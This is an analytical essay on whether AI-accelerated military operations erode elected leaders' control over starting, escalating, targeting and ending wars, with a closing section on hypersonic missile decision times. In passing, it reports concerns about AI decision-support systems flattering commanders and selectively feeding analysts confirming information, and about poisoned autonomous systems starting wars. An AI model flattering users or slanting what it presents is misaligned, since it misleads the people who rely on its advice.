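# Civilian and Political Control over War Decisions When AI Speeds Up Military Operations

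## Who decides about war, and which decisions are at stake

Civilian control of the military is the rule that the armed forces act on the authority of civilian political leaders and answer to them. In a democracy, those leaders are an elected legislature and either a president or a prime minister with a cabinet. Political control is their practical ability to decide whether a war starts, how far it goes, what the forces may attack and when the fighting stops. A country can have civilian control but little political control, because its generals may be loyal while its ministers learn of an important decision only after someone else has made it.

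Artificial intelligence has made this distinction more important. Militaries now use software to sort surveillance data, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and attack them, often faster than a cabinet can meet. Some writers argue that this speed leaves elected leaders with only nominal authority. Whether they are right depends heavily on the decision in question, since some wartime decisions take seconds and others take months.

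### Two accounts of civilian control

A state wants armed forces strong enough to win its wars and obedient enough not to start them. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed to achieve both through a division of labour he called objective control. As Risa Brooks describes it in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), civilians decide when and how to use force, officers plan and carry out the operations, and neither interferes in the other's work. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* presents this as a bargain in which civilians grant officers autonomy in military affairs and officers serve whichever civilians legitimately hold power.

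Generations of American officers were taught this model. Brooks objects that it needs a clear line between political and military activity, which many conflicts lack. Her opening example is President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, during which General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander there, pressed for more troops. Ten years later he explained that the war had been the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the soldiers to reach his operational objectives. Yet the number of troops was one of the most political questions of the war. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) adds that Huntington's model may fit only a few cases in American history. Officers have often played Congress and the president against each other to get their way.

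The objection matters for fast operations because seemingly technical decisions, such as how many targets a staff can approve in a day, may widen a war. A leader who leaves all technical decisions to officers may therefore also give them some control over the war's scope.

Peter Feaver, another political scientist, takes a less trusting view. *Armed Servants* (Feaver 2005) treats civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent, in the economists' sense. A principal delegates a task to an agent with its own interests, and must then find out whether the agent is doing the work as instructed. On this account, obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* makes the historical point against Huntington that American civilians habitually intruded into military affairs during the Cold War, and the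 United States prevailed anyway.

Feaver's version is more useful because it divides control into instructing, monitoring and punishing, and one can check separately whether there is time for each. It also allows for technology that strengthens civilian control. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, compared limited uses of force from different technological eras. They argued that better monitoring had let civilians watch operations more closely, that officers felt they were losing autonomy, and that the two sides bargained more over resources as a result. The comparison covers only a few cases, so its evidence is limited. But even when civilians can watch an operation without slowing it, they need time to intervene, so a president may follow a strike on a live video feed and have no chance to stop it.

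### Four decisions

Political leaders first decide whether to start a war. In the United States, the standard example of a presidential system, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Congress has done so eleven times, in five wars, most recently in June 1942, according to *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service study. Since then, Congress has instead passed authorizations, which are statutes that permit the president to use force in a named place or against a named enemy. Presidents have welcomed these authorizations without conceding that they need them. Asked in January 1991 whether he needed a vote before attacking Iraq, George H. W. Bush replied, "I don't think I need it." Congress formally held the power to start a war, but presidents exercised it in practice long before anyone worried about AI.

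In a parliamentary system, the cabinet depends on a majority in parliament, so the executive and the legislature are harder to set against each other. The legal rules still vary widely. A British prime minister and cabinet can order forces into action under old powers of the Crown, and a vote in the House of Commons is a matter of custom rather than law. A German government normally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before it sends armed forces into combat abroad.

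Fighting escalates when it becomes more intense, spreads to new areas or takes new forms, and at least one side regards the change as significant. The American president decides whether to escalate as commander-in-chief, and in Britain and Germany the cabinet does, each within any limits the legislature has set. In 1983, for example, Congress required a new statute for any substantial expansion in the number or role of American forces in Lebanon. Escalation is hard to control because it can happen without any single decision to escalate. A series of strikes that are each routine to the side carrying them out may look to the other side like a new kind of war.

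Targeting, the choice of what to attack, happens at a much lower level. No legislature picks targets. In both kinds of system, a political leader, usually the defence secretary or minister, approves rules of engagement, which are orders specifying when, where, against whom and with what the military may use force. Leaders may reserve decisions about the most sensitive targets for themselves, while commanders and crews decide the rest.

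War termination consists of the decision to stop fighting and the execution of that decision by forces in the field. A president or a cabinet can order a ceasefire. The legal end of a war is separate, and in American practice it has come by treaty or statute, sometimes years after the fighting. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but Congress did not declare the state of war over until October 1951. A legislature also does not stop a war just by withdrawing its authorization. Congress repealed its authorization for Vietnam in 1971, but American forces kept fighting there until 1973. A parliament can go further and bring down the government that is waging the war.

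### Three ways to exercise control

Leaders can control any of these decisions by making it themselves when it arises. To do so, they need up-to-date information about events, a working link to the forces, and decision time, which is the time left for the leader after allowing for detection, assessment, consultation and carrying out the order. This form of control is the most exposed to a compressed timeline, where the time between learning of an event and having to act on it is shorter than the normal decision process needs.

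Political leaders can also set limits beforehand. This guidance may take weeks or months to write, but the writing is done in relative calm and takes no time during the crisis itself. It does require leaders to anticipate the events that should change what the military is allowed to do. When Congress authorized the Marines to stay in Lebanon in October 1983, it gave them eighteen months and named four events that would end the permission sooner, including the withdrawal of all the other countries in the force.

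Limits can also become outdated within minutes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

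Finally, leaders, legislatures and courts can judge decisions afterwards. They have plenty of time by then but lack information. They need records of what happened, access to secret material, and enough technical understanding to interpret it. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* points to the controversies over drone strikes and detention, where court cases and parliamentary inquiries changed how governments operated without affecting any individual strike. In Feaver's terms, this is the punishment side of the relationship between civilians and the military, and it works mainly because officers expect to be punished for misconduct. It would be wrong to rely on it equally for all four decisions.

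A military makes thousands of targeting decisions, so reviewing last month's strikes can improve next month's. But a country decides to start a given war only once, and the war is already under way by the time anyone can assess the results of that decision.

### The clocks

The durations below are orders of magnitude.

| Activity | Typical duration | Who acts | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
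| Missile defence | Seconds | A crew, or a weapon under its supervision | The flight of the incoming missile |
| Strike on a fleeting target | Minutes | A commander, under rules of engagement | How long the target stays where sensors found it |
| Cabinet meeting, or a president's meeting with advisers | Hours to days | The head of government and senior ministers or officials | Gathering people, intelligence and legal advice |
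| Legislative vote on war | Days to weeks | A majority of the members | Drafting, debate and disagreement |

The duration for missile defence and fleeting targets is the time the enemy allows, whereas for cabinets and legislatures it is the time the institution takes, which the institution can shorten. In August 1964, President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam the same day that reports of a second attack on American destroyers reached Washington. He asked Congress for its support the next day and signed the resolution five days later.

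The time Congress takes to act on a president's request for war or the use of force varies widely, according to dates collected by the Congressional Research Service. Congress declared war on Japan in 1941 on the day Roosevelt asked. It took four days to declare war on Germany in 1917, seventeen to declare war on Britain in 1812, and about nine weeks to act on Eisenhower's 1957 request for authority to use force in the Middle East. Disagreement seems to account for part of the difference. Only one member of Congress voted against war with Japan, whereas the Senate approved the War of 1812 by 19 votes to 13. A legislature can act very quickly when nearly all its members already agree, but its vote also checks the executive least in those cases.

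Slow political decisions do little harm, though, when a war can be seen coming. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the United States had some 350,000 troops in the region by the end of the year. Bush asked Congress for a resolution supporting the use of force on January 8, 1991, and both houses passed it on January 12. By then, Congress had had five months to see a war approaching. The difference in speed between political and military decisions becomes serious when the whole crisis is short, or when a decision made in seconds commits the country to something that a cabinet would have wanted to discuss. A cabinet will never decide on a single missile interception, but it can decide months earlier whether a ship's crew may fire without asking.

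### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the "loop"

Two kinds of AI system speed up these decisions. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's main directive on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a person, who then decides. The best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using machine learning to flag objects in drone footage for human analysts.

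The usual way to describe human oversight of a weapon is by the operator's place in a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and they include guided missiles that find their own way to a target a person has chosen.
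- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The Pentagon counts these operator-supervised weapons as autonomous.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation and nobody supervises each attack.

Weapons of the last sort are older than the present debate. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radars, arguably met the Pentagon's definition. A weapon's category also depends as much on orders as on engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. A change of policy could move the same drone from one category to another overnight.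 The definitions may also change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to rewrite the directive.

American policy has not required a human in the loop. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a US government paper of 2018 explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. People may exercise that judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling each shot. Limits that they set beforehand can therefore satisfy the rule. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu went further at a British panel covered in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. Dear expected humans to stand "before the loop" as warfare speeds up, and thought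 that insisting on someone inside it would mean choosing to lose.

All these phrases describe an operator's relation to a weapon. The human in the loop is almost always a soldier or officer rather than an elected official, so a military could keep a person in every loop and still leave the cabinet out of the decision on a major escalation. A government can also keep a good deal of political control over a weapon that no human steers, for example by carefully deciding where and when a ship's automatic defences may fire.

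The vocabulary doesn't fit decision-support systems well, because a person formally makes every decision. According to Oxford Political Review, leaders and commanders who use these systems keep their authority, but they have less time to deliberate, and software has already ranked their options. The Pentagon's directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear whether that exclusion covers software that plans operations and proposes courses of action.

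Such software could also be used beyond the battlefield. Erskine and Miller (2026), introducing a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, describe two ways AI can become involved in that decision. It can advise the leaders who are deliberating, or it can carry out self-defence automatically. In the second case, a machine's response to an apparent attack might start the fighting before any political leader has considered whether to fight.

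## The argument that speed empties political control of its content

The fear that fast military operations will leave elected leaders with authority in name only rests on an argument that few writers set out in full. Most versions need something like these four premises:

1. AI shortens military operations until they take less time than political deliberation.
2. A side that waits for its leaders to deliberate loses to a side that doesn't.
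3. Governments therefore let commanders or machines decide, or leaders approve recommendations that they have no time to examine.
4. Leaders who can use their authority only beforehand or afterwards do not really control what happens.

The conclusion is that leaders keep formal authority over war but lose control of it. Facts about weapons and staffs can support the first three premises. The fourth is partly a claim about what "control" means, so battlefield evidence alone will not settle it.

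### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

During the Second World War, "hyperwar" meant a war fought in many theatres across the globe at once. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, gave the word its present meaning in a 2017 article, "On Hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's vignettes, in which swarming weapons act in real time without human decisions. According to the American Security Project, the article defines hyperwar as conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is the American colonel John Boyd's model of how people make decisions in combat. In its popular reading, whoever completes the loop faster wins.

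Husain and Allen expected people to give broad instructions while machines planned and carried out the mission, making thousands of individual decisions. Writing in 2021 for NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, Husain still expected automation to minimize human control over most decisions. Husain also ran a company that stood to gain if armed forces believed this.

Some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) reached a similar idea after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. The result prompted high-level PLA seminars. According to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), these thinkers anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Kania added that the PLA had no official AI strategy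 at the time. Its leaders were reluctant to delegate to their own junior officers, and might be just as reluctant to delegate to software.

Official Chinese statements have since leaned towards caution. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reported one such statement, alongside a Pentagon assessment that the PLA was aiming for "algorithmic" warfare by 2030. Public statements are weak evidence about what an armed force is building, but these suggest that the singularity is not settled Chinese doctrine.

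Both ideas began as predictions that machines would take over generals' decisions, most of which presidents never made. *The Politics of Speed*, a 2026 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala for the United Nations University, most clearly extends the ideas to politicians. Marwala argues that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design, and that a widening gap in speed may shift control over peace and war from elected officials to autonomous systems. The essay gives no case in which this has happened.

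Oxford Political Review's 2026 version of the argument applies even without autonomous systems. In its account, delay was politically useful because it gave leaders time to weigh consequences, justify themselves and absorb dissent. Once software attaches high confidence to a recommendation, disagreeing can look reckless and waiting can look incompetent. This pressure seems a more plausible danger for a cabinet than machines taking over the decision, though it is harder to measure.

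### Four routes by which leaders could lose control

**Authority moves downward.** White (2026), an essay from the US Army War College, argues that the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop is shrinking to "predict-act". The software forecasts what an enemy will do and attaches a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold, the system acts without a human decision. White counts some air defences as early examples, including the American Aegis and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome. People still set the threshold, and White says commanders should require near-certainty when a crisis is unclear and accept less when survival depends on a fast defence.

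White describes these safeguards as the responsibility of commanders. But deciding how sure a machine must be before it fires in a crisis largely means deciding how much risk of war to accept, which is a political judgement. A government could lose control of that decision because nobody thought to ask the minister what the threshold should be.

**Options arrive already framed.** By the time a leader sees the choices, software may have selected the relevant facts and discarded most of the alternatives. *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, from the National Defense University's research institute (INSS), attributes military advantage more to "control over the decision environment itself" than to better sensors or faster weapons. Haste makes the framing problem worse because nobody has time to ask what the software left out, but even a president with a week to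 decide may be choosing among three options that a program picked out of thirty.

Human staffs frame options too, but software adds failures of its own. Paul Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) warns that a system might selectively feed analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. The PLA's newspaper similarly called AI models' tendency to please their users a "severe threat" to command decisions, in an article covered in the South China Morning Post's *China’s military warned against dangers AI sycophancy battlefield*.

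**Decisions become too numerous to examine.** Hill and Gerras (2024), also of the Army War College, compare the officer in an AI-enabled command post to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. Lucy hides the surplus in her hat, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped chocolates, speeds up the belt. Officers who can't slow the flow of decisions will also improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without the required scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that the software handles more cases alone.

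Bundling is the most relevant of these to political control because it looks orderly. An officer who approves a package of two hundred actions is formally in the loop for each one, but knows about as much as a supervisor watching from outside. Hill and Gerras call the result an "illusion of human control". They think that lethal decisions by machines are probably inevitable and that keeping people at every step may make the whole system perform worse, and they don't conclude that armed forces should slow down.

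**Fighting could start before leaders can meet**, even if they would have made a sound decision. UNU gives the example of a system that estimates a 70 percent chance of enemy aggression and puts its side's forces on a defensive footing. The enemy's system classifies this as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first estimate. White compares this kind of escalation to the stock market "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. A similar exchange between nuclear-armed states could become a "flash war" before leaders knew there was a crisis.

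The analogy shows that interacting programs can produce a result nobody ordered, but not how likely this is in war. Two armed forces do not trade with each other continuously, and a government can decide in peacetime which systems may respond automatically.

### When AI advises leaders and when it acts for them

Most research on military AI concerns how armed forces fight. A smaller literature concerns the decision to resort to force. The distinction Erskine and Miller draw between systems that advise and systems that act recurs throughout this work. Their 2026 collection contains 13 further articles, by authors from fields including law, physics and philosophy.

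When AI systems act on their own, a malfunction may put a state at war. Erskine and Miller summarise three scenarios by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in which an autonomous system starts a war by mistake because it is flawed, because someone has poisoned it, or because it is competing with another AI system. In one scenario, a confrontation between underwater vehicles escalates partly because the machine cannot understand a warning shot. A human captain would probably know that the shot means "turn back". Deterrence depends on such signals, and each side usually assumes that a person with ordinary fears is reading them.

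Erskine and Miller identify automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow computer-generated outputs, as the main danger when AI only advises. They fear that leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons could end up merely endorsing outputs they "can neither understand nor effectively audit". People may defer even more readily to a language model that seems to reason and reflect as a person would.

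A leader may also receive several AI-generated assessments at once. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each could develop its own AI systems. Erskine and Miller treat this mainly as an added burden in a crisis. But competing assessments might also help a president, because a disagreement between two agencies is a reason to ask how each reached its view.

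AI also weakens accountability after the decision. When officials consider a war, they normally leave minutes and memos that investigators can use to hold them to account, as Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq did. An opaque AI recommendation leaves investigators less to examine. One contributor, Sarah Logan, therefore proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that investigators can apportion responsibility without a complete record.

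Vold is more optimistic than some contributors, arguing that decision-support systems could improve strategic reasoning by narrowing the courses of action, helping people to visualise a situation and offsetting fatigue. But narrowing the options is also what critics mean by framing. Its value probably depends on whether the leader can find out what the software excluded and why.

Erskine and Miller call their central prediction, that AI will increasingly enter these deliberations, "speculative". They support it with the use of AI in other fields, reported tests of systems that predict attacks, and AI companies' agreements to supply American defence agencies. This is decent evidence that leaders will receive AI-generated advice, but much weaker evidence about whether they will defer to it. The collection includes an experiment by Lushenko on what leads American officers to trust AI in strategic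 decisions, but those officers are not the elected leaders whose control is in doubt.

### How well the premises hold up

AI plausibly shortens some operations below the time deliberation takes, as missile defence did before the recent advances in AI. It is harder to extend this claim to decisions about war and peace. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) reviews Boyd's ideas and describes critics who find the OODA loop of little use beyond tactical matters such as air combat, for instance in nuclear brinkmanship or civil wars. Johnson replies that they have misread Boyd, who cared less about speed than about orientation, the work of making sense of a situation through experience, culture and new information. On either reading, a faster loop is not enough for a good strategic decision.

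But Johnson also argues that small disputes can have strategic consequences, so confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its effects. A cabinet may have a week to decide whether to go to war, but an exchange of fire at sea on Monday may leave it little choice. The objection is right that strategic decisions stay slow, but those decisions may no longer matter by the time leaders make them.

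AI could also give leaders more time. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, says in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that AI helped analysts predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance. She doesn't say how much AI added to what human analysts would have concluded without it. She also discloses that she advises Rhombus Power, a supplier of warning software that the statement praises. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense field reports as they go up the chain of command.

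AI leaves leaders less time to decide if it shortens the time available for a response by more than it shortens the staff work. Suppose a government must respond within ten hours, and its staff need eight to establish the facts and prepare options. The leaders have two hours left. If software cuts the staff work to three hours, they have seven. But if the enemy's software lets it strike sooner, so that the government must respond within five hours, the leaders are back to two. The net effect may differ between a missile attack and a slow military build-up.

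The premise that the waiting side loses is much weaker. Annett, in *Decision based artificial intelligence and the strategic reordering of military*, predicts that differences in the capability and speed of decision-making will be decisive. They obviously can be for a ship under missile attack, but speed also creates risks. White notes that an enemy could feed false signals to a predict-act system to provoke the pre-emptive move the enemy wants. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and CNAS reports that automation had contributed to the operators' failure to understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the American military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

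A side can also lose an engagement by waiting and still not lose the war, so leaders sometimes have good reason to wait anyway. The premise is most convincing where one missed shot means the loss of a ship or a city, and least convincing for a government considering whether to attack first, since that government largely sets its own deadline.

Governments also choose some of the haste. Oxford Political Review points to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American programme to combine data from all the armed services, with the explicit goal of shortening the time from detection to action. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) describes a drive to apply AI as quickly as possible across the Pentagon's work. Adopting software quickly does not necessarily speed up decisions, and CNAS expects AI to transform warfare over decades, with bureaucracy and slow procurement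 as the real obstacles. Political leaders can change the policies that promote speed, but a rival's choices limit how freely they can do so, because a government that slows down alone takes a risk it would not face if both sides slowed down.

The claimed shift of authority to commanders or machines matters only if it includes decisions that leaders used to keep, since they have always delegated tactics. Technology can also move authority up, so faster communications alone don't determine who decides. Kania found that information technology had worsened a habit among PLA commanders called "skip-echelon command", in which they bypass intermediate ranks to direct even tactical units. Coletta and Feaver described closer civilian monitoring, which also suggests that authority can move up.

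The other half of this premise, that people will approve what they can't examine, has better support at lower levels of command. Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target that an AI system proposed and felt like "a stamp of approval". This is one person's testimony about handling dozens of targets a day. A cabinet makes far fewer decisions about war and is more likely to face the problem indirectly, when it approves a campaign based on totals that nobody below it has properly checked.

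The argument depends most on its remaining premise, that authority used only beforehand or afterwards is not real control. The earlier premises are already roughly true of missile defence, yet few people conclude that elected leaders have lost control of war because a ship's guns fire automatically. Taken strictly, the remaining premise is too broad. It implies that legislatures have little real control, since they govern almost entirely through rules they write in advance, and that no government ever controlled an admiral who was weeks away by sailing ship.

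A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Limits set in advance still depend on foresight, and review afterwards helps only if the country can survive and correct the mistake. The military could withdraw the Patriot after two terrible errors, but a country may be unable to recover if an automated exchange starts a war between nuclear powers.

The most useful evidence would come from cases in which forces with pre-set limits met something their leaders had not anticipated. If those forces usually stopped to ask, and a new order reached them before the damage was irreversible, the argument fails even if operations become much faster. To test how software advice affects decisions, governments could run war games in which ministers receive the same options in different rankings, then see whether their choices simply follow the software's ranking. It would also help to know how often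 real leaders send a recommendation back, though most of those records will be secret.

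## How much time leaders have: the case of hypersonic missiles

Missiles are a good test of the claim that faster weapons leave leaders no time to decide, because analysts can estimate how many minutes most of the steps take. The usual example is the hypersonic missile, which flies through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Officials, journalists and scholars have said that it drastically shortens the time leaders have to decide.

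In a missile attack, a leader's decision time comes down to a subtraction:

> decision time = flight time − detection and assessment − assembling and briefing the decision-makers − transmitting and executing the order

The calculation of how much time leaders have matters only if they must respond before the missile lands. A president who plans to retaliate with submarines hidden at sea can take days to respond, however fast the missile is. When the response can't wait, a new weapon can leave leaders less time to decide by arriving sooner or by making the warning take longer to interpret.

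### How the missiles fly

A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes and falls away, and the warhead then coasts along an arc through space. Warheads have travelled at hypersonic speed in this way for more than half a century, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, so the new weapons are not unusual for their speed. Over intercontinental distances, the usual arc climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth because that path needs the least energy.

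The same missile can also reach its target sooner by flying a depressed trajectory, which is a lower and flatter arc. On this path the rocket meets more air resistance, the warhead heats up more, and accuracy suffers. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that American and former Soviet submarine missiles could still attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometres away, and possibly 3,000.

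A hypersonic glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but it soon comes back down into the atmosphere, pulls out of its dive and glides at an altitude of tens of kilometres. A hypersonic cruise missile stays in the atmosphere and uses an air-breathing engine. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, expect cruise missiles to be slower than gliders and to have a shorter range.

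Top speed alone doesn't determine which missile arrives first. A ballistic warhead has farther to go but meets almost no air, while a glider takes a shorter path and slows down all the way. In a steady glide, it slows at roughly this rate:

> deceleration = (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v the glider's speed, r its distance from the centre of the Earth and L/D its ratio of lift to drag. At 6 kilometres per second, the v²/r term (the effect that keeps satellites up) offsets more than half of gravity, so the glider needs less lift and experiences less drag. With the lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 that Tracy and Wright use, it loses about 1.6 metres per second every second. It slows to 3 kilometres per second after gliding about 6,000 kilometres, and by then it is losing speed twice as fast. Covering that distance takes about 21 minutes, compared with 17 if the glider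 had kept its initial speed.

### Working the sum

Most of the figures in this table come from *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018). Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher and a co-founder of Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. The glider is China's DF-17, which has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres according to the Congressional Research Service. Its flight time is an estimate based on an assumed average speed of one to two miles per second.

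| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile fired from close in | Regional glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 15 | about 8 to 21 |
| Assessing the warning | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Transmitting and executing the order | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 | 2 (transmission only) |
| Left for assembling, briefing and deciding | 20 to 22 | 5 to 7 | about 3 to 16 |

American warning crews have three minutes after the first satellite and radar reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. The table applies the same figure to a regional attack for lack of a better one. Blair puts the time needed to launch the silo-based missiles at less than five minutes from the president's order. The higher figure comes from a 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), which estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude in about seven minutes.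 That figure is more relevant if the missiles have to get clear of incoming warheads.

Twenty minutes seems longer than most published estimates of the time an American president would have to decide in an intercontinental attack. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote at most twelve minutes. Blair writes that the president may have six or fewer in some high-threat situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three at best. If all these estimates start from roughly the same flight time, they imply that detecting the launch and finding, connecting and briefing people takes between eight and eighteen minutes.

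So the largest and least certain demand on leaders' time has little to do with the missile. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, the American and Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks, lists the steps involved in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Officials must connect the president to the command system and verify his identity. They must then brief him on the enemy's probable intentions, the available responses and the likely casualties, and he may want advisers who are hard to find. He must also consider whether the warning is false. Blair reports that when North Korean and other launches set off emergency conferences, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. The briefing on options can shrink to 30 seconds.

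The submarine column shows that if assembling and briefing take even eight minutes, no time remains to decide on a launch before impact. This problem is much older than hypersonic gliders. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history in the National Security Archive's collection called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. The Soviet capability did not necessarily mean that Moscow planned such an attack, and the CIA (1982) judged it unlikely that Soviet submarines would use depressed trajectories.

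A president who runs out of time to launch before an attack lands also loses less than it seems. The president would lose the option of using the silo missiles, along with whatever that option adds to deterrence, but American submarines on patrol would survive. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, describe officials going back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, with waiting always available, rather than moving in a straight line from warning to launch. In their view, the pressure to fire silo missiles before losing them would be high only during a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

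### Do gliders arrive sooner?

Tracy and Wright modelled a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass, launched on identical rockets at a target 8,100 kilometres away. The glider, based on an experimental American vehicle called the HTV-2, began its glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres along its route, at 6.1 kilometres per second. The remaining 5,000 kilometres take about sixteen minutes at the speeds in their model. The glider arrived somewhat sooner than a ballistic warhead on the usual high arc, but later than the same warhead on a lower path, known as a depressed trajectory. An enemy that only wanted a shorter flight time could therefore use ordinary missiles on the lower path.

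The HTV-2 last flew in 2011, and Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether it was a good model for newer gliders. By the deceleration formula above, doubling the lift-to-drag ratio would shorten a 6,000-kilometre glide starting at 6 kilometres per second by about three minutes. That would matter to a president with six minutes, but it is far from the revolution the weapon's promoters describe. The modelling does not cover cruise missiles, which fly differently.

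The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (January 2023) reached a similar result by comparing the non-nuclear hypersonic missiles that the American armed services were developing with ballistic missiles carrying manoeuvrable warheads. The services wanted weapons that could hit targets thousands of kilometres away in about 15 to 30 minutes, and the office concluded that either type was fast enough. Hypersonic missiles would probably be no more likely to get through unless the enemy had very effective long-range defences, which no potential adversary had deployed. They would also cost about a third more, at $17.9 billion for 300 missiles over twenty years, compared with $13.4 billion for the ballistic missiles.

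Gliders aren't clearly faster than ballistic missiles over regional distances either. A ballistic missile on its most efficient arc covers 2,000 kilometres in roughly eleven minutes, so by the slower half of the estimates, the DF-17 would arrive later. Flight times in a regional war are short because the distances are short. Either weapon would still arrive far sooner than an aircraft or an older cruise missile, which would take hours.

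### Which warning disappears

The stronger argument that hypersonic missiles leave leaders less time is that ground radar detects gliders later. Because the Earth curves, a ground radar can detect an object at height *h* only out to a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. That distance is about 3,600 kilometres for a warhead 1,000 kilometres up, but about 700 kilometres for a glider at 40 kilometres. At 4 kilometres per second, the glider covers that distance in three minutes, while the warhead on its high arc would give the radar crew around twelve minutes of warning.

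Infrared satellites detect heat from above. They can spot the launch of a glider as well as that of a ballistic missile, because both use the same kind of large rocket. According to Tracy and Wright, they can also detect most of the glide, because friction with the air heats the vehicle to well over a thousand degrees. If a glider started at 6 kilometres per second, the older American satellites could follow it for its first 19 minutes, or about three quarters of its maximum range, and the newer ones could follow it almost to the end. Once it became too dim even for the newer ones, it could still reach anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

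A satellite track does not show where the glider will turn next. The Congressional Research Service expects the United States to detect the launch but to be unable to predict the flight path. The president might therefore know within minutes that a missile was coming, but not learn until near the end of its flight whether it was heading for a missile field, a naval base or the capital.

The loss of early radar detection could also delay the assessment of an attack. Chambers and colleagues explain that American procedures require confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. If confirmation of a glider had to wait for ground radar, it would come about three minutes before impact, and a silo launch takes five to seven minutes. Leaders could then no longer confirm the attack and launch silo missiles before impact,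 even though the glider flew no faster than the missiles it replaced. How serious this is depends on what else commanders would accept as a second source, and on whether radars elsewhere had detected the rocket as it climbed. Chambers and colleagues warn that high-speed manoeuvring weapons may leave less time to develop and carry out a response.

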